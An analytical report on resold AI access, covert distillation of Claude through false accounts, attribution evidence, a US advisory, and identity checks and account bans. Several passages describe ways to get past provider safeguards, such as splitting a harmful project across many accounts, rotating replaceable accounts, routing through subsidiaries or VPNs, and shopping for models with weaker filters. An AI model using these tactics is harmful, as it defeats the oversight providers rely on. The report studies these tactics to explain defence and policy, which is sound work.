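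The reseller controls the model name, the answer and the bill that a buyer sees. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that customers cannot access the model's weights or the computers it runs on. A seller can also substitute another model for only some requests, or recognise test questions and use the advertised model to answer them.

Partial substitution is hard to detect even without such tricks. Suppose the real model answers 84% of test questions correctly, the substitute answers 37% correctly, and the reseller uses the substitute for one request in ten. The average score falls only to about 79%. To have a good chance of noticing the drop, a customer would need to put roughly a thousand questions to the reseller and another thousand to the official service. Customers who use a reseller because they cannot access the official service cannot easily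 make this comparison.

### What happens to the provider's filters

The effect on output-side controls depends on where the reseller sends the request:

| What the reseller does | The original provider's filters | Other limits on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards the request to the advertised model | Run, using the reseller's account details | None needed |
| Sends it to another company's hosted model | Do not run | The other company's filters |
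| Runs an open-weight model on its own computers | Do not run | Refusals trained into that model, and any filter the reseller adds |

When the request reaches the real model, the provider's classifiers still run, but the provider applies user-specific rules to the reseller rather than the buyer. A 15-year-old who buys access through an adult's account gets the adult's limits unless the provider infers the user's age from the conversations.

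Transfer stations weaken account review more, because they mix many customers in each account and spread each customer's requests across many accounts. If a customer splits a harmful project into 20 harmless-looking requests and the reseller distributes them evenly over 50 accounts, no account receives more than one of them.

If a reseller substitutes another model, the original provider never receives the request, but the buyer may still blame that provider for the result. For example, a user who receives harmful instructions from a model labelled "Claude" cannot tell whether Anthropic's filters failed or never ran.

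## Mass copying of Claude through false accounts

Some buyers of resold Claude access want to train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using false accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. In September, it described further campaigns by seven laboratories, including the original three. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company.

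### How distillation works

In the simplest form of copying, a developer sends many tasks to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. The student learns from worked solutions that its developer would otherwise have to pay people to write or use a lot of computing power to find. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. The developer then uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat behaviour that earns high scores. Some developers also have the teacher write new tasks.

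None of this requires the teacher's weights, because the developer needs only the kind of answers any customer receives. Most output-side controls don't catch it, because a request to fix a program is harmless in itself and a classifier that looks for weapons advice will let it through. Anthropic's February disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), explains that the pattern becomes clear when tens of thousands of similar requests, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrive through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

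Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic calls this legitimate. It uses the word "illicit" only for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to reproduce another company's model without permission. The training is the same in both cases, so the dispute is about how a laboratory got the answers it trains on.

### Why the copying goes through intermediaries

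Anthropic refuses service to China, citing national security, so a laboratory in Beijing can't open an account in its own name and has to use someone else's or go without. If Anthropic lifted the block, the copying would still break its terms of service, but some of the traffic might come from accounts that Anthropic could easily trace.

According to Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the laboratories generally use the same transfer stations as other Chinese customers. Some also get Claude's answers indirectly. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from unnamed data vendors. Qian had written only that such logs may have become a commodity. This route is especially hard to block because the requests come from ordinary users with their own purposes, and the laboratory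 never contacts Claude.

Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 false accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person. DeepSeek did the same to some people who used its models through coding tools, including an IT operator handling data from a Russian defence agency.

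If Anthropic is right, these people got past its country block without trying to, and probably without knowing that they were using Claude.

### How much Anthropic says they copied

The February total covers MiniMax (over 13 million exchanges), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic counted about 24,000 false accounts across the three campaigns. It also described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

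The September report gives separate figures for five of the seven laboratories:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | False accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
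| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so a larger total doesn't necessarily mean a higher daily rate. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate. The five laboratories' exchanges total about 190 million, more than eleven times the February figure. The copying may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it.

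Not every exchange became training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems.

In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic had given a much lower figure for Alibaba: more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 false accounts (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The letter covered 22 April to 5 June, and the September report covers May to July. The two periods overlap by five weeks, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. If both counts are complete, the total from 22 April to the end of July is between 151 million and about 180 million exchanges.

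The two figures are compatible if the campaign sped up. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all 28.8 million fell within the overlap, the remaining 122 million would require about 2.2 million a day from 6 June to 31 July, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports. Anthropic may also have traced more of the May traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

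The account numbers are harder to match. The September report lists nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool, gives no size for the second, and does not repeat the June figure of almost 25,000. The second pool may have held most of the accounts counted in June, or Anthropic may have changed how it counted.

### The arithmetic of replaceable accounts

Suppose Anthropic detects each request from a false account with probability *p*, independently of the others, and closes the account when it does. Let *L* be the average number of requests an account sends before Anthropic closes it. The account always sends a first request. With probability 1 − *p*, that request goes undetected, and the account then sends *L* more on average. So *L* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*L*, which gives *L* = 1/*p*. On average, *N* accounts send *N*/*p* requests in total.

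If *p* is 0.1%, an account lasts 1,000 requests on average. A network of 20,000 such accounts would yield 20 million, more than all three laboratories collected in the February disclosure. The reported campaigns come out as follows:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, February disclosure | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
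| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 |

Dividing accounts by exchanges gives 0.15% for the February campaigns and 0.09% for Alibaba's spring campaign, which would estimate *p* if every account had been banned. The true rates were probably lower, because some accounts may still have been open when Anthropic stopped counting, and some carried other customers' requests, which the totals leave out. Moonshot averaged 56 exchanges per account, but its operators may have spread the work across many accounts, so the figure doesn't show that Anthropic caught it especially quickly.

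An Alibaba account that stayed open for all 45 days of the spring campaign would have averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which is normal for a programmer. A per-account limit low enough to stop that would also stop many honest customers. On the busiest day, accounts averaged about 860 exchanges each, so a limit could have caught that day's activity.

A usage cap also helps less than it might seem. If an account may send at most *m* requests, its average yield falls from 1/*p* to (1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*)/*p*. With *p* at 0.1% and a cap of 500, the yield falls from 1,000 requests to about 394, so the operator needs roughly two and a half times as many accounts. If replacing an account costs a total of $20 (an invented price), the replacement cost per request rises from 2 cents to about 5. Some buyers would give up at that price, but a company that saves months of research might not.

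Linking accounts changes the result much more. Suppose that each detection lets Anthropic close *k* accounts on average, because it can see that they belong together. The operator then runs out of accounts after about *N*/*k* detections, and each detection comes after 1/*p* requests on average. The total yield is *N*/(*kp*). For 20,000 accounts and *p* at 0.1%:

| Accounts closed per detection | Total requests before the accounts run out |
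|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million |
| 10 | 2 million |
| 100 | 200,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 |

Raising *p* a hundredfold has the same effect in the formula as raising *k* a hundredfold, but in practice *p* has little room to rise. To match *k* = 100 without linking accounts, Anthropic would have to detect one in ten requests that look like ordinary programming work, and a classifier that strict would block many honest programmers. Linking can raise *k* into the thousands, since a network's accounts may share payment methods, computers and timing. It also raises *p*, because the suspicious pattern often appears only when someone looks at many accounts together.

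When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's campaign, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Closing a whole pool achieves little if the buyer has another one that Anthropic hasn't connected to it. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. Some of the accounts that served Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so closing one network can disrupt several campaigns.

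Wrongly linking accounts to each other does more harm than wrongly banning a single account. People in one office may share a network address and a company card, and if Anthropic mistook them for a network of false accounts, they would all lose access at once.

Blocking most of a laboratory's exchanges may still leave it with enough for distillation. If Anthropic had stopped 90% of Alibaba's exchanges from May to July, about 15 million would have remained, slightly more than MiniMax's reported total in February. Anthropic says that distillation produced significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it has not said how many are enough.

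### How Anthropic identified the laboratories

Because a reseller's account details hide the customer, Anthropic needed other evidence of who sent the requests. In February it cited IP addresses, request metadata, the computers the requests came from and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

Anthropic's most specific evidence is metadata that it says led to individual DeepSeek researchers and, in the Moonshot campaign, matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic hasn't published the metadata, but if its description is accurate, this is a strong reason to attribute the campaigns to the two companies. The accounts attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns, which is better evidence that the accounts were connected to one another than that DeepSeek was behind them.

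Anthropic attributed a campaign to MiniMax based on metadata, infrastructure and timing. The campaign fit MiniMax's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch alone is weak evidence, since any heavy user of Claude might want the newest model.

In a September report, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions but explained less about how it reached them. Much of the report describes what the laboratories did with Claude's answers, such as Alibaba's use of them to train three generations of its Qwen models. Such claims need further evidence, because Anthropic can see requests to Claude but not what happens on a competitor's computers. SenseTime may have accidentally supplied that evidence by using Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs.

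Other claims depend more on inference. Anthropic says that MiniMax secretly owns a proxy service that sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and concludes that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations for training. An ordinary reseller might also sell only those models because its customers can't get them elsewhere. The conclusion therefore depends on MiniMax owning the service, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that.

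### The American advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation officially. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. All but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report.

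The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and judge that the Chinese government is "likely" aware of it, which is not an accusation that Beijing directed the campaigns. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek allegedly copied.

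The advisory supports Anthropic's main accusation, but some of its details don't fit together:

- It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for a later version, but not for the original R1.
- Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could use without a false account.
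- It says that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top publicly available model, to train Kimi K3. In its own account of Moonshot, Anthropic says that the forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to its Opus models, and it doesn't mention Fable.

The agencies name the models and skills that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba each targeted but don't say how many accounts or exchanges were involved, so readers can't use the advisory to check Anthropic's totals.

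Other American companies have reported similar campaigns. According to Just Security, an online journal of national security law, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Google documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. These reports make it less likely that Anthropic misread its logs, although all three companies compete with the laboratories they accuse.

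The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for unusual accounts, share information with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers could move suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. A customer suspected by mistake would then pay for one model and unknowingly receive another, as can happen with a dishonest reseller.

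### Replies from China and from American industry

China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day. In the translation published in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry calls the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral, common practice. It accuses Washington of double standards, saying that American companies' own reports show they distil Chinese models. It also calls the geographical restrictions in American user agreements unfair terms, and threatens countermeasures if the United States uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

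The ministry's comparison is accurate about the training method but not about how the laboratories got access, because anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and train on its outputs without a false account. The ministry did not respond to the claims about false accounts or about customers whose requests went to Claude.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP. Alibaba also did not immediately respond to Reuters in June.

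American companies disagree about how strictly the government should restrict distillation. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter in July, signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data collection. The signatories preferred narrow legal and commercial remedies to sweeping restrictions. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, made a similar distinction when the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he defends distillation that makes smaller, more efficient models and condemns "large-scale, covert industrial distillation".

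Government action against China can also affect customers elsewhere. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because officials feared military intelligence users in China and other countries might gain access to them. Freifeld reports that Anthropic responded by switching the models off worldwide. By September, Fable was publicly available again.

### What no outsider has verified

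No independent researcher has published a check of Anthropic's claims about how many accounts and exchanges were involved, which laboratories were responsible, or which models Claude's answers helped to train. Only Anthropic has the full logs of requests to Claude. Nobody has measured how much weaker Qwen or Kimi would be without Claude's answers.

Anthropic has reasons to emphasise the threat, since it competes with the accused laboratories and supports US controls on chip exports. In February, it argued that the copying strengthened the case for those controls, and it sent the June letter to senators before a hearing on AI. But the figures are embarrassing for Anthropic, because they show that laboratories it tried to exclude sent Claude more than 150 million requests in three months.

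A lawsuit could force both sides to produce evidence. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. American developers also face lawsuits over their own training data, as CyberScoop noted in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. An auditor could instead examine a sample of Anthropic's logs in confidence and publish only the conclusions.

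The claim about Moonshot was easier to test from outside while the forwarding was happening. Moonshot publishes the weights of some Kimi models, so researchers could have run a downloaded copy, sent the same questions to Moonshot's hosted service, and compared the answers, much as Zhang and colleagues did with resellers. But Moonshot may have forwarded only some customers' requests, so a tester could have missed the forwarding.

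### Whether the safeguards disappear in the copy

In February, Anthropic warned that models built through illicit distillation were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and that the danger would grow if laboratories published the weights. In September it said more firmly that the safeguards "do not transfer".

A model copied from Claude lacks Anthropic's classifiers and account reviews, which stay on Anthropic's computers. But a model that another company builds without copying Claude lacks them too.

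A student model can learn the refusals trained into Claude if its training examples contain them. If a laboratory collects only solutions to programming problems, the examples will include few refusals and the student will learn little about what to decline. A laboratory that wants its model to refuse certain requests can collect examples of Claude refusing them or train the refusals itself. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. The safety of a copied model therefore depends partly on what its developer chose to teach it, and only tests of the finished model can show whether it is safe.

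Anthropic's more worrying claim, based on its own research, is that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with biological or cyber threats even when few of the collected exchanges concern those fields. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on almost every task. That is plausible, though the distilled model would probably still need to have learned the relevant biology in its earlier training. Anthropic gives no figures with the claim and doesn't name the distilled model or describe the tests.

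A fair test of whether access to Claude gave the laboratory something it couldn't get legally would start with three copies of the same open-weight model. Researchers would train the first on Claude's answers and the second on the same number of answers from an openly available teacher, and leave the third unchanged. They would then test all three on dangerous tasks and measure how often each refused. The first copy would have to beat both of the others, because a gain over the unchanged copy alone might come from any good training data.

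Zhipu's attempt to copy cyber skills is the best evidence that a provider's filters can limit what others learn from its model. Anthropic says that Zhipu first targeted Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards had degraded the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. False accounts got Zhipu access to Fable, but it couldn't train a model on answers that the safeguards withheld. Such filters protect only the subjects they cover, and a laboratory can still look for the provider with the weakest ones.

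Closing a laboratory's accounts does not take back the answers it has saved. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but by then MiniMax had collected millions of exchanges. If a laboratory publishes weights trained on such exchanges, nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

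## Identity checks, account removals and vetted access

During the copying campaigns, Anthropic was already checking more than a customer's apparent location. In September 2025 it began excluding companies based on who owned them, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for identity documents. From 1 October 2026, users in Hong Kong and Russia reported that it was closing their accounts in large numbers.

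### Excluding companies by their owners

Anthropic's earlier rules restricted use by location, so a Chinese group could use Claude through a subsidiary in a supported country. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic prohibited use by any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, including the majority-owned companies described earlier, whether they are owned directly or indirectly. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad can't easily resist that pressure.

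Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese-owned companies as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. But OpenAI and Anthropic already refused service inside the country, so only the restriction based on ownership was new.

The ownership test is harder to apply than a country block. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Malaysia. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company 36% of the Malaysian firm, but it can probably control the firm because it holds a majority at each step. Anthropic's general wording about control would seem to exclude the firm, but Anthropic doesn't explain in its statement how it counts indirect ownership.

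A company's internet connection and payment card don't show who its shareholders are, so Anthropic depends partly on business customers' contractual promise to follow its policy on supported regions. It also depends on other sellers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, which bill those customers. The ownership rule also covers these customers, as The Decoder noted in 2025, but the cloud company may know more about them than Anthropic does.

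The location rule still applies to companies that pass the ownership test. In June 2026, JPMorgan Chase removed Claude from the AI models that its Hong Kong staff may use, according to American Banker's *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*. The bank is American, but those employees work in a territory that Anthropic does not support.

### The first identity checks

In mid-April 2026, Anthropic added a page titled *Identity verification on Claude* to its help centre. According to the page, users may be asked to verify their identity when they use certain capabilities, or as part of "routine platform integrity checks" and other safety measures. The user shows an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who registers for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, which OpenAI also uses to check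 the age of some ChatGPT users, runs the process.

The business check can establish that a company exists and that a real person is registering it, but it doesn't by itself reveal who owns the company. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company has a genuine Singapore registration number, so Anthropic would have to consult shareholder records to find the parent.

Anthropic has described the purpose of the checks in different ways. A spokesman, Michael Aciman, said in June that they applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026)). The help page describes wider uses, including access to certain capabilities. Both descriptions may be accurate for different cases, but a user asked to verify their identity can't tell which applies.

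The privacy policy that covers the checks took effect on 8 July and applies only to consumer accounts. Techzine suggested that Anthropic might want the checks so it could bring back its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which a US government order had just closed to foreign users. Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, according to PPC Land, and the order came on 12 June, so it cannot have prompted the policy. The order may still have given Anthropic another reason to use the checks.

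### Ant Group and ByteDance

In early July 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that large Chinese companies were using Claude despite the ownership rule. According to OODA Loop's summary of the report, *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, the Chinese payments group Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal company network connected to its Singapore entity.

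The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reimbursed engineers who bought personal subscriptions and used them through VPNs. According to the article, other companies went through foreign subsidiaries that bought access on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In response, Anthropic said that it prohibits access from China, works with partners to find and ban violators, and is the only leading AI developer that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies abroad. Its statement does not confirm what Ant or ByteDance did.

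The arrangements would get past different checks. Ant's Singapore entity could truthfully give a Singapore address and payment method, so only an ownership check would exclude it. A ByteDance engineer with a personal subscription appears to Anthropic as an individual, so Anthropic would have to find out both where the engineer was and whom the work was for.

According to Free Press Journal, the practices broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law. Anthropic therefore could not count on prosecution, and its main sanction was to close accounts, which threatened companies with the loss of a useful tool.

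Anthropic ran some of its detection on customers' own computers. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* describes reports of hidden code in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, that could flag users based in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. Thariq Shihipar, who works at Anthropic, called it an experiment from March to stop account abuse. Alibaba then banned its employees from using Claude Code. Hiding such a check may help a provider catch more people, but it also gives honest customers a reason to wonder what else the program reports.

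### The removals from 1 October 2026

On Thursday 1 October, Claude users in Hong Kong began reporting on X and Reddit that Anthropic had closed their accounts. Some had used the service through VPNs for months. The South China Morning Post collected the complaints, and two Russian outlets, CNews and Inc. Russia, repeated its report for readers who feared the same treatment.

According to CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN*, one Hong Kong user posted an email in which Anthropic's security team cited "suspicious signals" and a breach of its rules. The email, as CNews describes it, did not mention VPNs. The South China Morning Post inferred from the sudden rise in complaints that Anthropic was deliberately tightening restrictions. Anthropic had not announced a new policy on VPNs or published the number of accounts it had closed.

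The timing in Russia is less clear. Inc. Russia dates mass closures there to 1 October as well, but CNews, in an article citing a post from 2 October, had not found many Russian complaints. More complaints may have come in over the following days. Kommersant's *Claude выпутывается из VPN* also reported that Russians had lost accounts. There had been earlier waves in the spring and in May, when several hundred Russian users lost access.

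Some of the Russians who lost accounts in October said they had paid $200 a month and had connected from the same foreign IP address for over a year. If so, Anthropic did not rely only on spotting addresses that jump between countries. Managers at Yandex and Sber, two large Russian companies, were among those who published Anthropic's letters. Their employers could also have raised suspicion, but the letters did not specify a reason.

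Three kinds of evidence about these removals deserve different weight:

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's published rules | Nobody may use Claude from Hong Kong or Russia | How Anthropic finds such users |
| Emails that users posted | Anthropic gave "suspicious signals" as its reason | Which signals it meant, and whether every copy is genuine |
| Users' and experts' explanations | Many people connect the closures with VPNs or passports | Whether either was the cause in a given case |

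### Did Russian passports lead to bans?

In late October, users began to blame their identity documents for their account bans. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who lost access immediately after showing Russian passports. One said he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and paid for his subscription. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia.

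Anthropic's policy listed supported countries and regions but did not mention nationality. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published them. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone had caused a ban.

A ban that follows an identity check may not have been caused by the passport. If Anthropic asks for documents mainly from accounts it already suspects, many bans will follow a check whatever passport the user shows. According to one letter, posted by a user in Georgia, automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" and staff had then reviewed them. That fits a decision based on more than one document. But the bans reportedly came so quickly that the passport could plausibly have been the last signal needed.

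Other cases don't fit a simple nationality rule. Some Chinese passport holders passed the check and kept using Claude. According to Mosregtoday's *Забанили после загранпаспорта*, a Russian who worked from Russia through a VPN lost his account after showing his passport, appealed, and got it back about three hours later. He says he was in an unsupported country, so Anthropic's reviewers seem to have restored access for someone the location rule excludes. Kommersant reports that appeals rarely succeed.

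To learn whether passports affected who lost access, an outsider would need records of users whom Anthropic had flagged for similar reasons and who then showed different passports. If Russians lost access much more often than, say, Kazakhs flagged for the same reasons, the passport probably played a part. Anthropic has those records but has not published them.

Anthropic changed its rules again on 12 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that the updated policy ties eligibility to the user's location and the company's ownership, and that unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported area can lead to checks. Reviews still gave inconsistent results. One user said that a review accepted his Chinese passport on 31 October, but a second closed his account on 12 November.

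Ivan Kopylov, technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI, estimated that after the change Anthropic had blocked about nine in ten active Russian accounts or sent them for further checks, and that fewer than 5% of users who submitted documents passed. He drew on market contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying users, according to UA.News' *Nearly 90% of Russian users have lost access to Claude*. People who lost their accounts had more reason to post about it than people who did not, and the 90% combines closed accounts with accounts that only faced a check. The estimate suggests that blocks and checks were widespread, but it is too rough to establish how many accounts were affected.

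### Which signals providers combine

Anthropic does not publish a full list of its signals, and a public list would help people avoid them. Company statements and press reports describe the general kinds. Each kind also matches some people who are allowed to use the service.

| Kind of signal | Why it may suggest an excluded user | Who else shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The connection comes from an unsupported place or a VPN company | Travellers, staff on company networks, people who use a VPN for privacy |
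| Device settings | The clock or language matches an excluded region | Emigrants, and travellers who keep their home settings |
| Payment and phone number | The countries on the account don't match | Foreign students, recent migrants, people with a relative's card |
| Links between accounts | Many accounts share a device, a card or a pattern of use | Families, offices, universities |
| Identity document | The issuing country is unsupported | Citizens of that country who live elsewhere |

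Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic monitors computers' time zones. Roman Dushkin, the founder of a Russian technology company, told Kommersant that Anthropic's documents also mention rapid changes of address and Russian-language comments in code. Anthropic has not confirmed his reading.

Travellers' accounts are hard to judge because their location signals conflict. A Canadian programmer in Vietnam may have a Canadian card, a Vietnamese IP address and a laptop set to Toronto time, and a person hiding the fact that they are in an unsupported country may show a similar mixture. VPN users hide the one signal that would have cleared them. If a woman in Berlin always connects through a VPN, Anthropic doesn't see her German IP address and has to judge the account by its other signals.

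### A worked example of false positives

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 20,000 are used by people in excluded regions and 980,000 by permitted users. The provider flags any account that shows both a VPN address and a device clock set to an excluded region.

Suppose that 60% of the excluded accounts show the first signal, 50% show the second, and the two are independent. If the provider flags only accounts that show both, it flags 30% of the excluded accounts, or 6,000. Each signal also appears on 5% of permitted accounts. If the signals are independent there too, the provider flags 0.25% of permitted accounts, or 2,450. Excluded accounts would then make up 71% of the accounts it flags.

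But a VPN address and a suspicious clock setting may well occur together among permitted users. A Russian programmer who has moved to Georgia might use a VPN and leave his laptop on Moscow time. If 5% of permitted users show a VPN address and 40% of those also have the suspicious clock setting, both signals appear on 2% of permitted accounts.

| | Signals independent among permitted users | Signals linked among permitted users |
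|---|---|---|
| Excluded accounts flagged | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Permitted accounts flagged | 2,450 | 19,600 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 71% | 23% |

The provider catches the same number of excluded users in both columns. It can't tell which column describes its own service unless it investigates a sample of the accounts it has flagged.

The 2% false positive rate also understates the risk for permitted users with a VPN address. All 19,600 wrongly flagged accounts belong to this group of 49,000, so the rate is 40% within the group and zero for all other permitted users.

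An identity check can reduce the number of wrongful closures. Suppose the provider asks every flagged user for an identity document, and 90% of the permitted users pass. The other 10% have no suitable document, refuse to show one, or give up. Suppose also that 75% of the excluded users fail, while the rest pass with a borrowed identity. The provider then closes 4,500 excluded accounts and 1,960 permitted ones, so about 30% of its closures are wrong.

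If the provider had closed every flagged account without a check, it would have shut out 19,600 permitted users. The check lets 17,640 of them keep their accounts, but 1,500 excluded users also keep theirs, and the provider has to examine 25,600 documents. It never flags another 14,000 excluded accounts.

These rates are invented, and a real provider would use more signals. Anthropic attributes 5–7% of revenue to rule-breakers, but their share of accounts could be different, since a few heavy users may bring in much of the money.

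Providers also misjudge users' ages. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of the account closures, describes a user in mainland China who had kept his account for more than a year and had at first written to Claude only in English. Anthropic eventually closed the account because its system classified him as under 18. He was in an excluded region anyway, but an adult in Canada who wrote the same way might also have been misclassified.

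### What a passed check proves

A document and a selfie can show that a real person opened an account, but not who uses it later. The paid stand-ins in Indonesia use genuine documents that match their faces, so better forgery detection would not help.

A provider can repeat the selfie check at intervals, so the stand-in has to keep helping. It can also monitor whether the account's activity looks like one person's. Both measures add to the burden on honest users and bring back the signals that the identity document was meant to improve on.

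The check still makes it harder to create false accounts in bulk. If each person may open only one account, a network of 20,000 accounts needs 20,000 willing people, and recruiting them takes time and leaves traces. If the provider discovers one stand-in, it may also find the broker's other accounts. The check is a much smaller obstacle for a customer who wants only one account.

### Vetted access to stronger functions

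These errors matter more with vetted access, because an impostor gets what the provider refuses to customers outside the tier. Someone with a false account on an ordinary service gets roughly the same answers as any other customer.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest measured case. Borrowing an ordinary Astra account gives no advantage on the exploit-writing tests described earlier, but borrowing one in Daybreak Blue, the tier for vetted security professionals, would raise the success rate about 38-fold, to 92%.

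Anthropic also limits who can use some models. Its Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has announced that it is extending the project to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. The company's prospectus describes "trusted access programs" as part of its defence against misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

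The more harm a misuse does relative to the benefit of a legitimate use, the more accurate the vetting must be. Let *e* be the share of vetted access that goes to impostors, *b* the benefit of one legitimate use and *h* the harm of one misuse. Vetted access does more good than harm if (1 − *e*)*b* > *eh*, or equivalently if *e* < *b*/(*b* + *h*). If a misuse does as much harm as a legitimate use does good, *e* must be below 50%. If it does 99 times as much harm, *e* must be below 1%.

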